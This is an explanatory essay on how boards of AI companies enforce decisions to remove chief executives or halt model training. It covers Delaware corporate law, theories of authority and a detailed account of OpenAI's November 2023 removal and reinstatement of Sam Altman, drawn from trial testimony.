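# Enforcing the decisions of AI company boards to remove leaders or halt systems

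## What an AI company's board can decide and who has to carry it out

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. At some companies that build advanced AI, the board or one of its committees can also order engineers to stop training a model or to withhold it from the public. Directors carry out almost none of these decisions themselves. They depend on staff, investors, cloud providers and courts, who sometimes refuse, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he returned within five days.

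When a board votes to dismiss the chief executive and stop a training run, the process in which thousands of chips run for weeks to produce a new model, the vote produces only a resolution. Many people must then act quickly to carry it out. The company's lawyers have to confirm that the directors called the meeting properly and that enough of them voted. Someone has to tell the chief executive, and a successor has to accept the job. Administrators must cancel the old chief executive's access to accounts and systems, someone has to tell the bank who can now sign for the company, and senior managers must start taking instructions from the successor. For the training run, an engineer with the right permissions has to cancel the job, and everyone else has to leave it cancelled. If the chips belong to a cloud provider, its staff may have to act too.

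### Boards, parents and trusts

Directors act as a group, by vote. They appoint the officers, who are the chief executive and the other senior managers who run the company day to day. Stockholders, who own the company, elect the directors and vote on a few major matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter (the founding document that sets out who may decide what). The board decides the rest. It can delegate part of its work to a committee of a few directors, which has only the powers that the board's resolutions and the bylaws (the company's internal rules) allow.

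AI companies have added some less common bodies to this arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose because it has no stockholders. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic is also a PBC, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of its directors. The trustees hold special shares for a purpose and not for their own gain.

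The same people can sit on more than one of these bodies. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that tracks the promises OpenAI made to two state attorneys general, says the boards of the Foundation and the operating company overlap almost entirely. If the Foundation's board then voted on replacing the operating company's directors, most of those voting would be deciding whether to replace themselves.

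### Removal power and halt power

Removal power is the right to dismiss an executive or a director. Directors usually hold this power over officers, while stockholders, a parent organization or a trust hold it over directors. Several parties can also share it. In an earlier update, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI's nonprofit has the sole right to appoint the operating company's directors but a non-exclusive right to fire them.

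Halt power is the right to order that a model's training, internal use or release stop or wait.

Removing a leader changes who gives orders. Once the removal takes legal effect, staff need to learn only who is now in charge, and the successor can direct everything else if people follow the instructions. A halt is itself an order, and someone has to repeat it everywhere the model runs, including the training cluster, the copies researchers use inside the company, the servers that answer customers, and perhaps a partner's data centre. The model keeps running in any place they miss. Staff can comply with an order not to release a model by doing nothing, but an order to stop a training run requires someone to act, and the run stays stopped only while nobody with the right permissions restarts it.

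Some arrangements, such as advisory roles, can easily be mistaken for the power to remove leaders or halt systems. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its own board. He will also attend the operating company's board, but as a non-voting observer who can only argue for a halt.

An approval right is stronger than advice because its holder can block an action by withholding consent. Not For Private Gain describes the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board as having, in effect, such a right over OpenAI's safety decisions, up to and including halting a release. But an approval right covers only what management submits for approval. If nobody thinks a step needs consent, or people disagree about what counts as a safety decision, the holder may not learn of the step until afterwards.

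Management can also choose to pause work itself. When OpenAI's model Astra approached the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical, OpenAI paused some of its training and evaluation work. Not For Private Gain counts this as the company following its Preparedness Framework, its written policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The pause shows that OpenAI can stop work when its managers want to, but it is weak evidence about whether a board can halt work, because the managers who would have had to obey the board's order had already decided to pause. The harder test is a contested decision, meaning a removal or halt that the chief executive or most of the senior staff oppose.

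### Five conditions for a decision to take effect

For the noon vote to change anything, five things have to be true.

1. Information: the body knows enough to decide.
2. Validity: the decision is lawful, so that the right people voted, in the right way, on something that the charter, bylaws or contracts let them decide.
3. Compliance: the people who must act do so.
4. Means: the permissions, software, money and replacement staff that the decision calls for exist.
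5. Finality: nobody reverses it. An override is the right of another party to reverse a body's decision, change its powers or replace its members.

A board's decision fails if any one of the conditions it depends on is not met. Engineers who are willing to shut down a model cannot stop a copy they don't know about. Lawfully removing a chief executive has no lasting effect if the directors who voted for it resign the following week and their replacements reinstate the chief executive.

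Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A board that prepares in secret and moves fast gives its opponents less time to organise, which helps with finality. But it probably reduces compliance, since the staff hear of the decision with no warning and often with no reasons.

### Who decides when the board knows less

Lawyers mostly deal with validity, which concerns formal authority, meaning the right to decide under law, charter, bylaws or contract. The other conditions concern effective power, the ability to bring about what was decided, whoever holds the formal right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes a closely related distinction between formal authority and "real authority", meaning effective control over decisions. Its first example of a hierarchy is a board and its management.

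In their model a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. The projects all look alike until somebody studies them. Call the superior the board and the subordinate management. The board finds out which project is best with probability *E*, management does so with probability *e*, and each side bears a cost for trying harder. An informed board picks its own favourite, which is worth *B* to it. If only management is informed, it proposes *its* favourite and the board agrees, because on average that project is still worth *αB*. The number *α*, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how far management's preferred choice also serves the board. The board's expected payoff is

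*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of the board's own inquiries.

The board keeps its formal authority in every case, but in the cases that the middle term covers, management makes the decision in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9. The board then decides on its own knowledge 20% of the time, management's proposal goes through 72% of the time, and in the remaining 8% neither side knows enough and nothing happens.

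Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both make this rubber-stamping more likely. A superior with too many matters to watch learns little about each, and checks a project less carefully the sooner it will lose its value. Part-time directors who must judge a new model days before its planned launch face both problems.

An uninformed board can still protect itself by withholding approval. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole discuss a case where one of the possible projects would harm the superior. If the subordinate can provide facts that the superior can verify, the superior can withhold consent until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful project. A safety committee that cannot test a model could use its approval right similarly, by refusing to consider a release without the test results. This works only if the committee can check the results and management did not choose the tests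 to get a particular answer.

In the model, a subordinate also does better by keeping early information to himself when his interests differ enough from his superior's, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. So a board with strong formal powers over managers who disagree with it may hear less from them than a board whose managers trust it.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate can start a project without the superior's approval, and the superior can stop it later at some loss to herself. She stops it only when letting it continue would be a larger loss. A board that can halt a training run already weeks old is in roughly this position, since stopping wastes money and sets staff against the board. If the board never uses this power, it is hard to tell whether nothing was wrong or whether something was wrong but the losses from stopping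 had become too large.

### Orders that people will not accept

Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out quitting, which is a large omission for the noon vote. They set the payoffs so that the superior's choice never leaves the subordinate worse off than having no project, so he has no reason to leave. They note that quitting would enter the model naturally if her choice could hurt him badly, but they don't pursue it.

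Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell telephone company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. Newport's *Authority Revisited* contrasts this with the formal theory, in which authority comes down from above. Barnard thought that people accept an order when they understand it, believe it is compatible with the organisation's purpose and with their own interests as a whole, and are able to carry it out.

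The noon vote could fail for all of these reasons. A terse announcement leaves staff unsure what has happened. Some of them equate the company's mission with the dismissed chief executive, and others hold shares whose value is suddenly in doubt. The engineer told to stop the run may not have the permissions to do it.

Barnard also described a "zone of indifference", the range of orders a person follows without asking whether the sender has the right to give them. The more the rewards of the job exceed its burdens, the wider the zone is.

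One could reply that superiors have the last word because they can dismiss whoever refuses. *The Concept of Authority*, a journal article on this dispute, discusses a related idea from the organisation theorist Herbert Simon, the subordinate's "zone of acceptance". People inside the zone decide whether to comply on different grounds from those they use at its edge, so consent and coercion can coexist in the same company. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how effective the threat of dismissal is, which varies from one workforce to another.

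*Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik, 2006) models a manager who can give an order but cannot do the work, and a worker who may disobey. In the basic version, the manager can respond only by dismissing the worker and hiring someone else. The manager then bears the cost of finding and training a replacement, and the worker bears the cost of finding another job. Orders are less effective when the manager's cost is high or the worker's is low. Workers in that position have more say over their work, even when they know no more than the manager does. The paper also reports that, in a national survey of American organisations from 1996–97 and 2002, workers had more autonomy where they were costly to replace and had good prospects elsewhere.

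One extension of the model applies directly to a staff revolt. If each dismissal costs more than the one before, a manager with too large a workforce cannot enforce orders at all. A company can usually replace one engineer who refuses an instruction, but it may be unable to replace several hundred in the same week. If they know this, they have little reason to fear dismissal.

### What is unusual about AI companies

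Most boards dismiss a chief executive without anything like this happening. The directors name a successor and employees come to work the next day. Five conditions may therefore seem excessive for such a rare problem.

For an ordinary company, the theories above also predict the quiet outcome. Who runs the company falls well inside most employees' zone of indifference, and few of them have another job offer waiting. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds, however, that AI startups depend unusually heavily on scarce talent and on the resources of large technology companies. Their employees and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", also hold large stakes in future profits. When its restructuring closed in October 2025, OpenAI reported that Microsoft held roughly 27% of the operating company and the Foundation 26%, with current and former employees and other investors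 holding the remaining 47%.

In Marino and colleagues' terms, scarce skills raise the cost of replacing staff and lower the staff's cost of leaving. Unsold shares give each employee a reason to stay, which should widen the zone of indifference, but they also give the whole staff a shared reason to resist any decision that threatens the company's value. When a company depends on one or two suppliers, a single outside firm can make a decision much easier or much harder to carry out, by what it does with its computers or by offering jobs to people who walk out.

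The chapter's argument is about companies drifting towards profit and relies heavily on OpenAI, so it doesn't show how often a board at such a company would lose a contested decision. The problem also occurs outside AI. Economist Writing Every Day's *OpenAI, IZA, and The Limits of Formal Power*, a blog post written just after Altman's return, describes IZA, a German nonprofit institute for labour economics whose board had lost its main funder. The board decided to merge IZA with a smaller institute and replace IZA's well-liked chief with that institute's head. Hundreds of IZA's affiliated researchers threatened to resign, and the incoming head gave up the post. No share sales or cloud contracts were involved, but IZA was largely a network of academics who worked at other institutions, so they had almost nothing to lose by leaving.

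## When the removal of a chief executive takes legal effect

A chief executive loses the office the moment a valid vote passes, even if nobody else in the company has heard about it. Whether the vote is valid depends on state law and the company's own documents. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so the starting point for both is the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*.

### Two posts and two votes

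Many chief executives also sit on the board, and different people have the right to remove them from each post.

Section 142 lets the bylaws or the board determine how a company chooses its officers and how long they serve, but it doesn't specify who may remove them. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, a law firm's note on a 2015 Delaware case, explains that the board usually holds the power to remove officers, although a certificate of incorporation (Delaware's name for the charter) can expressly reserve it for stockholders.

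The case was about whether bylaws can do the same. John Gorman, the majority stockholder, relied on an amended bylaw that let stockholders remove officers and asked the court to confirm that Salamone was no longer chief executive. According to Richards Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone*, he argued that section 142 leaves the choice of officers to the bylaws. The court struck the bylaw down because it would have kept the directors from doing one of their most important jobs.

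The ruling probably also limits parent companies and trusts that elect an AI company's directors. They can't dismiss the chief executive by their own vote unless the certificate of incorporation gives them that right. Otherwise, they have to persuade the directors to do it, or replace enough of them and wait for the new board to vote.

Under Section 141(k), holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote can remove a director with or without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, stockholders can remove them only for cause unless the certificate provides otherwise. If one class of shares elects particular directors, only that class votes on removing them without cause. This rule suits an arrangement like Anthropic's, where a trust holds special shares that carry the right to elect directors.

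Section 141(k) does not give directors the right to remove a fellow director. If a chief executive also sits on the board, dismissing them as chief executive therefore leaves them a director, with a vote and a right to notice of meetings. Under section 220(d), any director can also examine the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to their position as a director, and a company that refuses has to prove to a court that the purpose is improper. These rights make it harder for the other directors to plan their next steps in private.

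To avoid a dismissed chief executive staying on as a director, a company could have each new chief executive sign a letter resigning the board seat on the day the job ends. A director's resignation can take effect when a later event happens. However, the only conditional resignation that section 141(b) expressly allows to be irrevocable is one that depends on losing a re-election vote, so a chief executive who saw the dismissal coming might try to withdraw the letter.

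### Notice, quorum and written consent

Directors can decide at a meeting or in writing. A meeting needs a quorum, which is a majority of all the directors unless the certificate or bylaws set a different number. A majority of those present decides. On a board of six, four directors make a quorum. If only four attend, three votes are enough to dismiss the chief executive, but if all six attend, four are needed. A tie leaves the chief executive in office. Directors can attend by telephone or video as long as everyone can hear everyone else.

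Section 141 sets no notice period for board meetings, so the bylaws normally do. If the organisers fail to give the required notice, absent directors have grounds to challenge the vote. Directors who attend waive the right to notice under section 229 of the Delaware Code, unless they came expressly to object at the start that the meeting was not lawfully called. A chief executive who joins an unexpected video call and argues for keeping the job may therefore have given up a valid objection to the lack of notice.

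Directors and stockholders can both act by written consent instead of holding a meeting, but the rules differ. All the directors must consent, so any one of them can block a written decision, including a chief executive who sits on the board. Stockholders need only enough signed consents to have won the vote at a meeting that everyone attended. They don't have to give notice beforehand, but those who didn't sign must get prompt notice afterwards. The stockholders' decision takes effect once enough signed consents reach the company.

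Both groups can also sign consents in advance. A consent can take effect up to 60 days later, or when a specified event happens within that period, and the signer can normally revoke it until it takes effect. Directors who expect trouble could use this to have the paperwork ready before they tell anyone.

A board could also authorise its safety committee to dismiss the chief executive, if the resolution or bylaws were clear enough. Section 141(c) lists the powers a board may not delegate to a committee, such as changing the bylaws, and dismissing an officer isn't on the list.

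### What a valid vote leaves in place

A valid vote ends the chief executive's title and authority to act for the company. But under ordinary agency law, an outsider who hasn't heard about the dismissal, such as a supplier, may still be able to hold the company to a contract that the former chief executive signs the next day. This is one reason for a board to tell its bank and main suppliers straight away.

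A board's vote to remove a chief executive doesn't cancel the employment contract, so the person removed can still have a claim for severance pay or breach of contract. The former chief executive also keeps any shares that have already vested and, if those shares carry votes, can vote them against the directors.

A dismissed chief executive can keep some practical control after the removal takes legal effect. The bank's list of authorised signatories (its mandate) and the old passwords stay valid until someone changes them. If the chief executive appointed everyone who has permission to change them, the board may have to rely on deputies who keep their posts and may still be loyal to their former boss.

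### Asking a court who holds the office

Sometimes two people both claim to be chief executive, or a dismissed chief executive refuses to leave. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law provides a quick lawsuit for these disputes. Fox Rothschild, a law firm that writes about Delaware cases, describes the lawsuit's purpose as resolving uncertainty about who holds office.

1. A stockholder, a director, or an officer whose title is in dispute applies to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes. Employees, lenders and customers can't apply merely because the result affects them. In a nonprofit without stock, the nonprofit's members take the place of stockholders under section 114 of the Delaware Code.

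2. The applicant delivers the papers to the company's registered agent in Delaware, who has to forward them by registered letter. Delivery to the agent counts as delivery to the company and to everyone claiming the office, so a dismissed chief executive can't hold up the case by avoiding the papers.

3. The parties usually ask for a status quo order, which sets out who runs the company until the judgment. Section 225 doesn't mention these orders by name, but Delaware judges commonly make them. A typical order allows ordinary business to continue and bars unusual deals unless the other side gets notice or the court agrees. At an AI company the two sides might well argue about whether starting a large training run is ordinary business.

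4. The case goes to trial. McNally (2017), in *Be Careful What You Ask For in a Section 225 Case*, puts the time from complaint to trial at 90 days or less, and shorter still if the matter is urgent enough. The court can compel the company to produce records that bear on the dispute.

5. The judge decides whether the appointment, removal or resignation was valid and who is entitled to the office. If no valid election of directors took place, the court can order one.

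The judge can consider more than the vote count. Morris James' *Chancery Resolves Section 225 Dispute and Declines to Invalidate Written Consents* covers a 2022 case, Zhou v. Deng, in which the removed directors alleged fraud and breaches of contract and of duty. The court considered whether these invalidated the removal and upheld the written consents. One contract claim, about stock purchases, failed because another lawsuit had already remedied the breach.

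If the board wins in court, the ruling settles who holds the office, and the court has some power to enforce it. Under section 227, the court can punish officers and directors for contempt if they disobey its orders. If the corporation itself disobeys, the penalty under that section is at most $5,000, which is too little to deter a company worth billions.

Judges don't generally order people to work for an employer, so engineers who dislike the successor can resign the day after the judgment. Even if the trial starts within 90 days, which is very fast for a court, most of a large company's staff could take other jobs before then.

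### OpenAI's vote and its bylaws

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The Economist article *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* reported that the last four had lost confidence in Altman, and that the company's January 2016 bylaws let a majority of the board add or remove directors.

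The nonprofit's bylaws, filed with California's attorney general as part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), largely confirm this. The nonprofit had no stockholders, so under its bylaws the directors were also its "members". Acting as members, they had the exclusive right to remove a director, with or without cause. They could do this in writing, without a meeting or warning, if enough of them signed to win a vote of the full membership. With six members, this required four signatures.

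Dismissing the chief executive was harder. The decision belonged to the board, or to an officer it had authorised, subject to any rights under an employment contract. The board could act in writing only if every director agreed. Otherwise it had to hold a meeting and give each director at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, or four days by post. Altman and Brockman were directors, so under these rules they couldn't be left out.

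However, the four could have avoided the notice rule by acting in two steps. First, they could have signed a consent as members, removing Altman and Brockman from the board. Once that consent took effect, the four would have been the whole board, and they could have dismissed Altman as chief executive by signing a unanimous consent as directors. Neither step required advance notice, though OpenAI would have had to notify Altman and Brockman promptly after the first, because they hadn't signed that consent.

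Dismissing Altman first, at a meeting Brockman didn't know about, would have been riskier because Brockman could have complained that nobody gave him notice. Altman heard of his dismissal on a video call. If that call was the board meeting, attending it may have waived his own right to notice, but it couldn't have waived Brockman's. Much in any lawsuit would therefore have depended on what the four signed and when.

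A challenger might also have pointed to a conflict in the same filing. The nonprofit's 2015 certificate of incorporation provides that it "shall not have any members", while the bylaws make every director a member. Delaware law doesn't allow bylaws to conflict with the certificate. The bylaws let the board remove directors only if the certificate permitted it, and the 2015 certificate didn't. So if there were no members, it is unclear who could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board. The argument might not have persuaded a judge, since the supposed members and the directors were the same six people. OpenAI could also have amended either document between the filing and the vote. The 2016 bylaws are good evidence that a majority had a lawful way to remove Altman, but they don't prove that the majority used it.

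Practising lawyers reviewed the episode for LegalTech News in January 2024, when no court had ruled on the question. They thought that the board had the legal power to remove Altman from both posts, and "presumably" the authority under its governing documents. They were less sure that the directors had met their duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, partly because Brockman had been excluded from the deliberations.

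Altman could have brought a section 225 case as an officer whose title was in dispute. OpenAI's investors were in a worse position. Fortune (2023) pointed out that they had no say in OpenAI's governance and little recourse against its directors, and a stake in the for-profit subsidiary didn't make anyone a member of the nonprofit. Altman was back in the job within five days, so he didn't need a court ruling. We can infer very little from his return about whether the vote to remove him was valid.

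### Arm China and the company register

A Delaware board can dismiss a chief executive without a government official recording the change. In some other countries the paperwork matters much more, as the British chip designer Arm found at Arm China, its joint venture with Chinese investors.

Arm China's board voted in 2020 to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, but he refused to leave. The vote couldn't strip him of the company seal, which Chinese companies stamp on contracts and official documents, or of his registration as the company's legal representative. Every Chinese company has to register a legal representative, who can generally bind it by acting in its name.

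Wu could therefore still appear to be head of the company to people outside the boardroom dispute. A bank clerk or customer who checked the register would have found his name there, and a contract he stamped would have looked properly authorised. For staff unsure whose orders to follow, the official record still named Wu despite the board's resolution against him.

To finish removing Wu, the board had to get someone else registered in his place. The company has to apply for that change, and the application ordinarily carries the company's seal, so the board needed either Wu's cooperation or an official willing to proceed without it. Wu stayed in control until 2022, when the authorities registered a successor.

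Outsiders would not rely on the board's decision until a registrar had acted on it, and the registrar didn't answer to the board. The seal makes this problem unusually stark in China, but an AI company incorporated in Delaware could face it too, at a foreign subsidiary that owns a data centre or employs a research team. Dismissing the parent's chief executive doesn't automatically change who is on the register there. The directors would need to find out beforehand which local posts the chief executive holds, who keeps any seals, and what documents each registrar will accept. They could also give the seal and the registered post to different people when they set the subsidiary up, so that no single person can block the change.

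## OpenAI in November 2023, a removal that lasted five days

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023 and named a replacement the same day. By the following Wednesday he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving. Unlike Allen Wu at Arm China, Altman had no company seal or official register to help him keep his job.

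The four directors needed other people's help at every step, and most of those people refused or changed their minds. Several witnesses described the five days under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman and others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026. The testimony came more than two years after the events, and some witnesses had interests of their own. One witness, Satya Nadella, was the chief executive of Microsoft, which was a defendant. Another, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, said he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

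### Why the four directors acted

Helen Toner told the jury that no single event had led to the vote. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her describing "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She said the process began when Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist as well as a director, confided his own concerns. Tasha McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that senior managers had also raised concerns (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

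Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. When lawyers questioned him in October 2025, he said it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Removal became feasible after several other directors left. He had also discussed the idea "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

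The independent directors, probably through Adam D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had told them. He wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as a disappearing email. (An April 2026 New Yorker investigation described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever had compiled with others.) Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

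The secrecy kept Altman from organising against the vote, but it also left the directors with evidence that few people had checked. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever didn't speak to several of the colleagues whom the memo named as witnesses, and when a lawyer asked him why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Much of the written case therefore rested on one serving executive, whom the board was about to put in charge. Publishing it would have exposed her, which may partly explain why the directors later said so little.

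Altman disputes the directors' account. The Mendocino Voice reported that, under cross-examination, he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

### Friday: a replacement and the first resignations

The board needed someone to run the company straight away. The directors told Murati of their plan on Thursday night, less than 24 hours before they carried it out, and she became interim chief executive.

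They also needed Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, to keep supporting the company. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) explained that the directors didn't need Microsoft's consent, and they didn't seek its help in advance. Court exhibits examined by GeekWire show that Murati phoned Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, just 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Scott wrote that she sounded as if she "had been run over by a truck". Nadella told the jury that a director should have contacted him first, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

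The board told Altman at noon San Francisco time that it was removing him. It said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. At a staff meeting two hours later, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. He later testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, so he was presumably unprepared for their reaction.

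The board next needed the cooperation of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The directors had removed him from the board but not from the company, and he resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, who led research, left the same evening with a few other researchers. That weekend, Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too.

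McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Employees knew both men well, while the board had offered only a short statement and a staff meeting. The directors were already losing employees' support, whether or not the vote was valid.

### Saturday and Sunday: looking for someone to run the company

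Murati carried out the board's first request but didn't support its decision for long. According to Bensinger and Babu (2026), she testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other. She still wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she pressed the directors to explain more fully why they had removed him. She replied "Sam this is very bad" when Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction.

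By Sunday, the strategy chief Jason Kwon, the chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and Murati had also sided with Altman and were reportedly pushing for a new board. An internal memo had told staff that the dismissal wasn't due to "malfeasance", but it gave no other explanation.

According to Sutskever, the executives told the directors in one meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these weren't among them. A charity's directors can reasonably think that its purpose matters more than the survival of its business. But Toner was speaking to people who needed a reason to keep working at OpenAI, and they heard that a director could accept losing the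 company.

Other investors, including Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global Management, reportedly also pressed for Altman's return. Thrive was leading a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and The Information reported that the dismissal had put the sale at risk. By Saturday, the directors were discussing Altman's return. The Verge reported that they had agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but missed the deadline for doing so.

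The directors also looked for another way to keep OpenAI running. Over the weekend they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Marketing AI Institute quotes Toner as saying that she didn't make the call happen and that she disagrees with Sutskever's recollection of the others' support. The talks ended very quickly because, as Sutskever remembered it, Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

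On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati planned to hire both men back and discussed this with D'Angelo. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Two other candidates, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, had reportedly turned the board down. Shear said he would investigate how the removal came about.

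The board now had a chief executive willing to work with it, but dozens of employees responded to his appointment by announcing they would resign.

### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft had spent the weekend preparing a place for them to go. Early on Saturday Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

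On Sunday night, with Altman still out of his job, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire him and key members of his team. Microsoft also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. GeekWire reported that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, based on what it would take to match their pay and unvested shares, and Nadella confirmed the figure in a deposition. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion from his trial testimony. The lower figure is about $32 million for each of 770 employees, though individual amounts would have varied widely.

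Nadella denied at trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said he had worried that employees would leave in large numbers, and that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing" but better than seeing them go to a competitor. This is plausible, since Microsoft had a lot to lose if OpenAI collapsed. But the offer to hire them weakened the board whatever Nadella intended, because employees could now leave together without having to find new jobs or give up the value of their shares.

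Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone also "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. Until then, the directors could argue that a smaller or badly damaged OpenAI was better than one they couldn't oversee. If nearly everyone moved to Microsoft, the same people would probably continue much of the same work at a company where the nonprofit had no authority.

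### Monday: the letter

On Monday 20 November, almost the entire staff signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. One count gives 745 signatures out of 770 employees and another gives 743 out of 778, so more than 95% signed by either count.

Sutskever was one of the signatories. He publicly apologised for his part in the removal, and said at trial that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His change of sides didn't reverse the vote, because Altman and Brockman were off the board and the other three directors were still a majority of the remaining four. But those three had lost the support of the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI, who had also written the case against Altman.

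### Why people signed

Because nearly everyone signed, it is very hard to tell why they did. Money would be the obvious explanation if only employees with large shareholdings had signed, and loyalty would be if only those who had worked closely with Altman had. There were too few non-signers to make such comparisons.

Brockman, Pachocki and the other researchers resigned on Friday, two days before Nadella announced his offer and before most people had reason to think the company might collapse. Support for Altman, or anger at how the board had treated colleagues, therefore explains these resignations better than Microsoft's offer does. Hundreds of employees also showed their support for him online. Some of that support may not have been fully voluntary. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't back Altman. She had an obvious interest in saying so, and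 a signature alone can't show whether she was right.

The letter's 745 signatures were not all votes of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared that without him the company would disintegrate and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

Murati also told the jury that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She, Sutskever and Campbell all gave fear of collapse as a reason for signing the letter or for wanting Altman back, which makes it the explanation with the most direct testimony. But Sutskever and Murati had both complained about Altman's conduct, and Campbell had her own worries about the company's direction. Their testimony helps explain why people with doubts came to support his return, but it is much weaker evidence of why other colleagues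 wanted him back from the start.

Employees had money at stake. The share sale to Thrive could have fallen through, though it went ahead after Altman returned, and Microsoft evidently believed that it would have to match employees' unvested shares to attract them. But staff who feared losing their shares and staff who feared losing the organisation both had reason to want the crisis over quickly. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about his own shares that weekend, but very few people would admit in court to signing for the money, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what the shares were worth.

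Many people blamed the board's silence. Murati asked for a fuller explanation, and Nadella said he never got a specific one beyond the phrase about candour. Better reasons might have persuaded some employees to wait, and they probably wouldn't have made things much worse. But Sutskever, who wrote the memo, and Murati, who supplied most of its screenshots, knew the evidence better than anyone except the independent directors, and within days both wanted Altman back. A lack of information can't explain their decisions, and it is unclear whether the memo would have moved colleagues who had heard only Altman's side.

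The effect of Microsoft's offer is hard to isolate because Shear was appointed the same night, and either event could have brought in many of Monday's signatures. Employees had begun threatening to resign before the offer, so Microsoft didn't start the revolt, but it made the threat much easier to carry out. This made collapse more likely, which gave people like Campbell a reason to sign even if they didn't want to join Microsoft or see Altman win. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board seem to have started the revolt, while Microsoft's offer and the fear of collapse seem to have made it nearly unanimous. It is unclear how much financial motives contributed to either.

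### Tuesday and Wednesday: the settlement

Altman testified that he was angry and hurt at first and didn't want to return. He then decided he was willing to "run back into the burning building", but only if the old board left and was replaced by a stable one that "would work with me".

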